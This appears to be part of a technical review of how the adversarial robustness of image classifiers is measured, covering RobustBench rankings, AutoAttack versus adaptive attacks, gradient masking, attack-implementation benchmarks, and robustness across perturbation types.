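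The best CIFAR-10 entry trained without extra photographs or synthetic images ranks 38th. It is a WRN-34-20 from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), with 58.09% robust accuracy. The PGD-AT model from Rice and colleagues has the same architecture and reaches 53.42%. With the same architecture and no added images, the lead over PGD-AT shrinks from about 20 points to 4.7, and training settings could account for some of the remaining gap.

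Other entries on the same list give a rough idea of how much data and network size contribute. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two WRN-70-16 entries, one trained without extra images at 57.14% and one trained with them at 65.87%. A later paper from the same group, Gowal's, used 100 million synthetic images to train a ResNet-18, which reached 58.50%, a WRN-28-10, which reached 63.38%, and a WRN-70-16, which reached 66.10%. These aren't controlled experiments, since other settings may have changed too, but differences of eight or nine points are larger than most gains that papers claim for a new loss function.

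The comparison is least reliable on CIFAR-100. RobustBench has no entry there from Mądry's group, and the PGD-AT model from Rice and colleagues ranks last of 38. That model is a ResNet-18 trained on the standard images, while the leader is a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic ones. The 24-point gap shows that robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 has risen a lot, but not which change raised it.

### When a better attack arrives

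AutoAttack can overstate a model's robustness, so RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy reported, under the heading "best known". On the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks, the "best known" figure differs from the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 98 models, and by more than one point for only four. The two figures agree for the other 82, though in many cases that may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

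Three of the four large corrections concern models that someone built by adding a component to an existing robust model. One component is a neural ODE block, a layer defined by a differential equation. The other, MeanSparse, is an operator that developers add after training to suppress small variations of a network's internal features around their average. Both looked like improvements until someone adapted the attack. The same thing happened to MeanSparse on the other tracks:

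| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
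| MeanSparse on Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

(The ℓ2 row assumes that MeanSparse started from the leading WRN-70-16, which has nearly the same clean accuracy.)

The component seems to add between one and five points in every row under AutoAttack, but every model is slightly less robust than the one it started from under the best known attack. Testers attacked the neural ODE block by reusing adversarial images built on the original model. They attacked MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by running APGD with an approximate gradient in place of the operator's own. MeanSparse probably obscured gradients that the standard attack could have used, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

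RobustBench also flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The warning appears beside the neural ODE model and the model with abrupt jumps in its output, whose accuracy later fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. It doesn't appear beside MeanSparse, so its absence doesn't prove that a score is sound.

These corrections explain why the top-ranked model differs between pages. Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust model on all four tracks. RobustBench ranks it second on both CIFAR-10 tracks and on CIFAR-100, and third on ImageNet.

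### Close rankings on ImageNet

A ranking also depends on which images the testers use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgments, and they list accuracies for 17 RobustBench models under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Two of these models change places:

| Model | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
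|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, a small transformer | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| WRN-50-2, a convolutional network | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |

WRN-50-2 leads by 2.4 points under PGD and trails by 0.7 under AutoAttack. All scores come from the same 1,000 images, so 0.7 points is seven images. Each AutoAttack score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even with shared images, a seven-image difference would be convincing only if the models disagreed on about a dozen images or fewer, and two networks this different almost certainly disagree on many more.

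The larger drop for WRN-50-2 is better established than the two models' order under AutoAttack. AutoAttack broke at least 60 more WRN-50-2 images than PGD did, compared with at least 29 more for XCiT-S12. The difference of 31 images has a standard error of roughly nine, so PGD seems to overestimate WRN-50-2's robustness more. *RobustBench* gives some further support for the AutoAttack order, with 41.78% for XCiT-S12 and 40.60% for WRN-50-2, a lead of 59 images on its standard 5,000-image ImageNet test.

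The two attacks rank the 17 models almost identically. Of the 136 pairs, only two change order and one becomes a tie, and the rank correlation is 0.994. In the re-evaluation by Croce and Hein, by contrast, changing the attack moved some models from the top of the list to the bottom. Many of those older models had misleading gradients, and the recent ImageNet models apparently don't. PGD is good enough to rank models like the recent ones roughly, but the stronger attack is needed to support a claim of a one-point improvement.

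Even with AutoAttack, the models at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard are too close to rank reliably. MIMIR leads another Swin-L model by 59.68% to 59.56%, or six images out of 5,000. On the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues used, MIMIR trails the same model by 61.4% to 62.3%, or nine images. Neither result is good evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

### The cost in clean accuracy

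RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but its adversarial tracks have only one undefended model each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to compare it with, and none for CIFAR-100. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with several references from ordinary training. The mean gaps, in percentage points, depend heavily on the reference:

| Track | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
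|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the largest drop in accuracy in every column, so that result doesn't depend on the reference model, but the comparison between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 does. Under ℓ∞, the drop relative to the best ordinary model is about six points larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Relative to ordinary models with the same architecture, the two drops are within a point of each other. Most of the apparent difference between those datasets therefore comes from the architectures that robustness researchers use. The ImageNet perturbation budget is also half as large, so equal drops don't mean that robustness is equally easy to achieve on both.

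The last column is the best estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it covers fewer models. For 94 of the 184 models with an architecture match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the network and used a related network instead. For example, WRN-70-16 is compared with the smaller WRN-40-8. On CIFAR-100, only ten of 38 models have an exact match, and using only those ten lowers the estimated loss by 3.5 points.

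Even exactly matched models differ in how they were trained. Many leading CIFAR models used extra or synthetic images, which can raise both clean and robust accuracy, while their ordinary counterparts often had only the standard data. On ImageNet, Bunzel took many references from the original training recipes, which are weaker than current ones. Both differences make the loss of clean accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is.

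For the best ordinary model on ImageNet, Bunzel lists the same accuracy, 91.0%, with and without extra data, and attributes it to CoCa. But CoCa's developers trained it on billions of images from outside ImageNet, so the filter for extra data evidently missed it. Bunzel cautions that the filter is imperfect and that the lists of CIFAR results contain only 20 to 22 ordinary models.

The means also mix old and new work. One CIFAR-10 entry, built for mathematical verification, has 44.73% clean accuracy, almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. For the ten most robust models on each track, the mean clean-accuracy gap is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet, all smaller than the gaps for the full lists. Clean and robust accuracy thus tend to rise together along the leaderboard because larger networks and more data improve both, even though changing β in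 TRADES raises one and lowers the other.

### What one ranking can support

Before RobustBench, each group chose its own attack, and weak attacks produced some very high scores. Readers can now compare a new defence with almost a hundred CIFAR-10 models under the same attack and budget. If the defence scores 50% and PGD-AT on the same network scores 53%, the defence ranks below PGD-AT, whichever surrogate loss its developers choose.

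However, the ranking compares individual trained models, while most papers make claims about methods. Two entries rarely differ only in method, and each is usually a single training run, so researchers can't use the ranking in place of a PGD-AT baseline they train themselves.

Ranking by robust accuracy alone also means assuming that every image is under attack. If an attacker alters a share q of the images and always uses the strongest attack, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The sixth-place model, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. The leader has higher overall accuracy only if q is above about 72%.

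The same formula gives the attack rate, q, above which a defence is worthwhile. The undefended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. PGD-AT from Mądry's group, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, beats it once q exceeds about 15%. For the current leader, with 93.68% and 73.71%, the threshold is 1.5%. The leader's threshold rises to about 7% if the alternative is the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data, which has 99.5% clean accuracy and presumably almost no robustness. These figures treat every error as equally serious, which is often wrong.

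The ranking of models under one kind of change is also a poor guide to their ranking under another. *RobustBench* gives an example in which three CIFAR-10 models classify 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. Under AutoAttack, the model from Carmon and colleagues has the highest accuracy of the three, at 59.53%, followed by the PGD-AT models from Rice and colleagues and then Engstrom and colleagues. In fog, Engstrom's model leads with 38.8%, followed by Carmon's with 31.1% and Rice's with 22.0%, while an undefended model reaches 74.4%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which the organisers note helps on average over all the corruptions in that test.

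The curves that Dong and colleagues recommended would show some of what the single score leaves out, such as accuracy at other budgets and under targeted attacks. But they take much more computation, and even 16 sets of curves are hard to compare by eye. A sensible compromise is to use the standard score for the main comparison and draw curves only for the new model and its PGD-AT baseline. RobustBench makes this easier because it lets authors download most of its models and run the missing tests on the ranked networks themselves.

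## Tests outside the standard suite

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. This makes scores comparable, but a defence may withstand all four and still be easy to break with a different attack. A tester who suspects this can study how the defence works and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the reported figure. Most of the defences added no robustness. Nearly all of their developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

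Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas rather than drawing them at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence from those years would fail. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so the list doesn't leave out any that withstood the attacks.

They expected one of the 13 defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, to resist their attacks because it looked sound. It uses one detector per class. When training each detector, the developers perturb only images from other classes, so the cat detector learns to reject perturbed images of dogs. In one version of the defence, the model predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. The developers had attacked this version by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But this can raise every detector's score together, including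 the correct one's, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other classes. After they had tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 37%, compared with the 55% that the defense's developers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues note that this is lower than the accuracy of plain PGD-AT. The targeted attacks helped here because it was easier to write a sensible loss for one chosen class than for "any wrong class that the model doesn't reject".

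Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with existing techniques, but no single strategy would have broken them all. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits what any fixed suite can establish.

### Why plain PGD-AT is less exposed

A PGD-AT model differs from an ordinary network only in its weights. It has no detector, added noise or image-cleaning step, so ordinary PGD attacks the complete defence and computes the right gradients. An adaptive attacker can still change the loss, the starting points and the targets, but generic attacks vary these too. Years of such attacks lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group by only a few points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but lists several limitations, including poor scaling to large models.

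Adding a component to PGD-AT can easily undo this advantage. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the model's output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. The developers claimed 50.0% accuracy for a ResNet-18 that combined this component with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. The model with abrupt jumps in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation uses the same component on another network, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%.

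Another defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. ME-Net's preprocessing probably causes the attack used in training to fail, so the model trains on examples that are far from the worst case and remains vulnerable to a better attack at test time.

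Even adversarial training without extra components needs checking for gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with accompanying test software, cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES masked gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

### A 2026 claim of robustness without adversarial training

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a model trained without adversarial examples, compared with 73.71% and 42.66% for the adversarially trained RobustBench leaders. They estimate that training their model took 358 times less computation than training the CIFAR-10 leader.

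Habibi and colleagues' method, oscillatory predictive learning, builds on a network from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). The network groups its internal features into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow of fixed length. Over several rounds, every arrow turns in response to the image and to the arrows around it. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours are meant to pull them back. They first train the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then train it on labels in the usual way.

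The arrows start in random directions. For randomised models like this one, AutoAttack has a version with two untargeted APGD attacks, which Habibi and colleagues ran with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. They also ran several other attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.81% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
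| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63% |
| PGD images built on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The model passes two standard checks for gradient masking. Its accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, and the gradient-free attack is weaker than the gradient-based ones.

The model by Habibi and colleagues fails a third check, because images built on a different network lowered its accuracy six points more than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed about 600 vulnerable images out of 10,000. Transferred images are usually the weaker test. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, PGD-AT kept 70.2% accuracy on them, about 22 points more than under a white-box attack. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. Their own results already lower the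 upper estimate of robust accuracy to 70.59%, below the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71%.

Some important tests are missing. The version of AutoAttack for random models has no targeted attack, although targeted APGD was the strongest single attack on most CIFAR-10 models in earlier evaluations. Habibi and colleagues also trained a model with fixed starting directions, for which they list 76.81%. The full AutoAttack would suit that model, but they don't report running it. They also don't report an attack designed around the oscillators or any test on ImageNet.

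The robustness also varies widely between training runs. When the arrows have four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy drops to 0.03%. Two runs in the appendix list identical settings, yet one has 75.85% robust accuracy and the other 30.13%. An unlisted setting may explain the difference, but the main result's standard deviation of 0.76 points over five runs probably makes the method look more dependable than it is. The claim is worth testing with a proper adaptive attack, but until someone does that, the results aren't good evidence that a model can match the best adversarially trained ones without adversarial training.

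### Testing the attacks

The attacks also need testing, because papers often compare them with unequal amounts of computation or rely on faulty code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and some of those implementations on four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' original developers.

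Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward passes (which compute the output) and backward passes (which compute the gradient) separately. This allows 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A limit on steps would be less fair because some attacks make several passes per step. The software counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

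Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how small its successful perturbations are. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found, and they treat these results together as the best known attack. They then plot accuracy against ε for this combined attack and for the attack under test. With ρ for clean accuracy, ε₀ for the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A\* for the areas under the tested and combined curves up to ε₀, the score is:

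local optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A\*)

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that break them are 4 and 8 brightness levels. Accuracy under the combined attack is 100% up to 4 levels and 50% from there to 8, so the area under that curve, A\*, is 6. An attack that needs 5 levels for the first image and 8 for the second has an area of 6.5, so it scores (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 6), or 75%. An attack that breaks neither image within the range has an area of 8 and scores zero. An attack's global optimality is its average score over all models.

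These are some of the global scores for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Implementation | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted runs | original | 97.6% |
| APGD, untargeted | original | 97.5% |
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| APGD, untargeted | ART | 77.5% |
| FGSM | several libraries | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8% |

All the attacks in the benchmark, including APGD with targeted runs, count any wrong label as a success. The targeted version leads untargeted APGD by only 0.1 points here, much less than in the re-evaluations of CIFAR-10 models. This is probably partly because both attacks get the same 2,000 passes, which the targeted runs have to share. The score also covers a range of budgets and includes an undefended model, so it is less informative about the standard budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the targeted version leads by 2.2 points,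 99.2% to 97.0%.

The same attack can perform very differently across libraries. With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in ART scored about 26%. By default, ART uses five random starts and the original uses one. The benchmark looks for the smallest successful perturbation by trying one budget after another, so the extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the attack reaches the smaller budgets. Running ART's version at one fixed budget with no limit on passes would avoid this problem, and the extra starts might help.

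Another large gap appeared on ImageNet under ℓ∞, where APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues observe that AdvLib uses the logit-ratio loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss may not fully explain the gap, though, because the two implementations performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

Evaluations of published defences also contain mistakes of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues found that the developers of one detector had left the sign function out of their PGD code. Cross-entropy gradients are tiny when a model is confident, so without the sign function the attack barely changes the pixels. Under one budget, this version of PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin loss, a much wider gap than usual. A paper that compares a new defence with PGD-AT should therefore report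 the attack's name, library, loss and number of restarts, and run the same code on both models.

### A million test images

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024; not the Feature Denoising group) attacked robust ImageNet models on a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points with a million images, compared with 0.7 with the 5,000 that RobustBench uses.

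The reported gap between robustness on this set and on the usual ImageNet images is significant. It can't be treated as a simple correction for sampling error, because the new images come from a different source and have captions instead of ImageNet labels. The gap suggests that robust accuracy measured on ImageNet may not hold for other photographs, but it doesn't show that the usual comparisons with PGD-AT rank models wrongly.

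Xie, Zheng and colleagues use a loss that combines the targeted and untargeted goals and changes their weights during the attack. An untargeted cross-entropy attack raises −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. A targeted one raises log p_w, where p_w is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The sum of these terms is the margin loss, z_w − z_y, the difference between the two classes' logits, which therefore gives both goals equal weight. Xie, Zheng and colleagues instead maximise p_w − p_y, whose gradient weights the untargeted part by p_y and the targeted part by p_w. For the panda image, the weights start at 0.84 and 0.11, so the attack at first mostly lowers the panda probability. The weights become equal as the gibbon probability rises to match the panda probability. Xie, Zheng and colleagues report that attacks with this loss beat earlier single attacks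 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Perturbations that training left out

A stronger ℓ∞ attack still measures only ℓ∞ robustness. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether adversarial training against one kind of change also protects against others. They trained ResNet-50 models on 100 of the ImageNet classes and attacked each model with five types of perturbation. Three limit the pixel changes by their ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and the other two work differently:

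- **JPEG** limits the change to the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to describe an image, instead of the change to the pixels.
- **Elastic** shifts the image's content by small, smoothly varying distances, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it.

Kang and colleagues used 32 attacks, with six or seven sizes of each type. They chose the sizes so that training against the smallest barely lowered clean accuracy, while the largest either caused many errors or changed the image enough to confuse a person. A narrower choice can give misleading results. When they deliberately picked unequal ranges, ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

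Training against large elastic changes generally raised accuracy under large elastic attacks but lowered it under all four other attack types. Training with ℓ2 perturbations transferred better, giving slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others. A model that scores slightly lower than PGD-AT on the standard ℓ∞ test may therefore score higher on most other tests.

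Kang and colleagues drew a random wrong class as the target for each image in both training and testing, so their models are not standard PGD-AT models and their accuracies probably overstate untargeted robustness. The comparison between perturbation types could also change under untargeted attacks if one type lets the attacker reach many wrong classes and another only a few. Kang and colleagues also weren't confident that their elastic attack found the worst perturbations, even with 100 steps.

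Common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, are a milder test because nobody picks them to fool a particular model. Habibi and colleagues tested their oscillator model on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. Its mean accuracy was 82.61%, compared with 80.69% for the same network without predictive pretraining. This 1.9-point gain is close to the 1.8 points that pretraining added on clean images, so the model may simply have become a better classifier. Pretraining added 11.7 points under AutoAttack, so a large gain under attack can evidently come with almost no extra resistance to common corruptions.

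### Average and worst-case scores

A tester who uses several perturbation types has to combine the results. The average score is the mean of the accuracies under each type. The worst-case score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every type, as if the attacker could choose the most effective type for each image. Some papers instead use "worst case" for the lowest of the separate accuracies, which is often higher than this per-image score and never lower.

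Two hypothetical models show how much the choice matters:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Elastic | Average | Lowest type | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Model B | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 34% | 30% |

Model A has the higher average accuracy, but Model B has the higher worst-case accuracy. The average depends on which attack types the tester includes. If the tester adds an ℓ1 attack under which Model A has 58% accuracy, Model A's average rises to 44.5%, although the model is no more robust. Adding an attack type can lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

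MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, scores models in this broader way. According to Talluri, it tests 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and the models' worst-case accuracy is below that of random guessing. This partly reflects the range of strengths. Any model fails once the perturbation is large enough, so including very strong attacks brings worst-case accuracy close to zero for all of them. Talluri also reports a 23.5-point gap between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models, but this is a single author's result and needs independent confirmation.

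### Whether a defence should answer for threats it never claimed to stop

Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence only under the threat model its developers had claimed it was robust to. This is a good rule for deciding whether a claim is true. If a paper claims 50% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, an attack that rotates the image doesn't refute it. Without the rule, a critic could dismiss any defence by testing it against another type of perturbation, and developers would have no fixed standard to meet.

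The rule is less helpful to someone choosing a model to use, because a real attacker need not stay within the developer's threat model. For this reason, Kang and colleagues recommend testing several types and sizes of perturbation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* counts the failure of robustness to transfer across threat models as a weakness of adversarial training itself.

The two positions are compatible if authors state their conclusions narrowly enough. Suppose a new defence beats PGD-AT by three points under ℓ∞ attacks and trails it by ten under elastic ones. Its developers can claim better ℓ∞ robustness, but they can't call the model "more robust than PGD-AT" without naming the threat model. The elastic result is also useful only if they test both models, because PGD-AT normally trains on ℓ∞ perturbations alone and may also do badly under other attacks.
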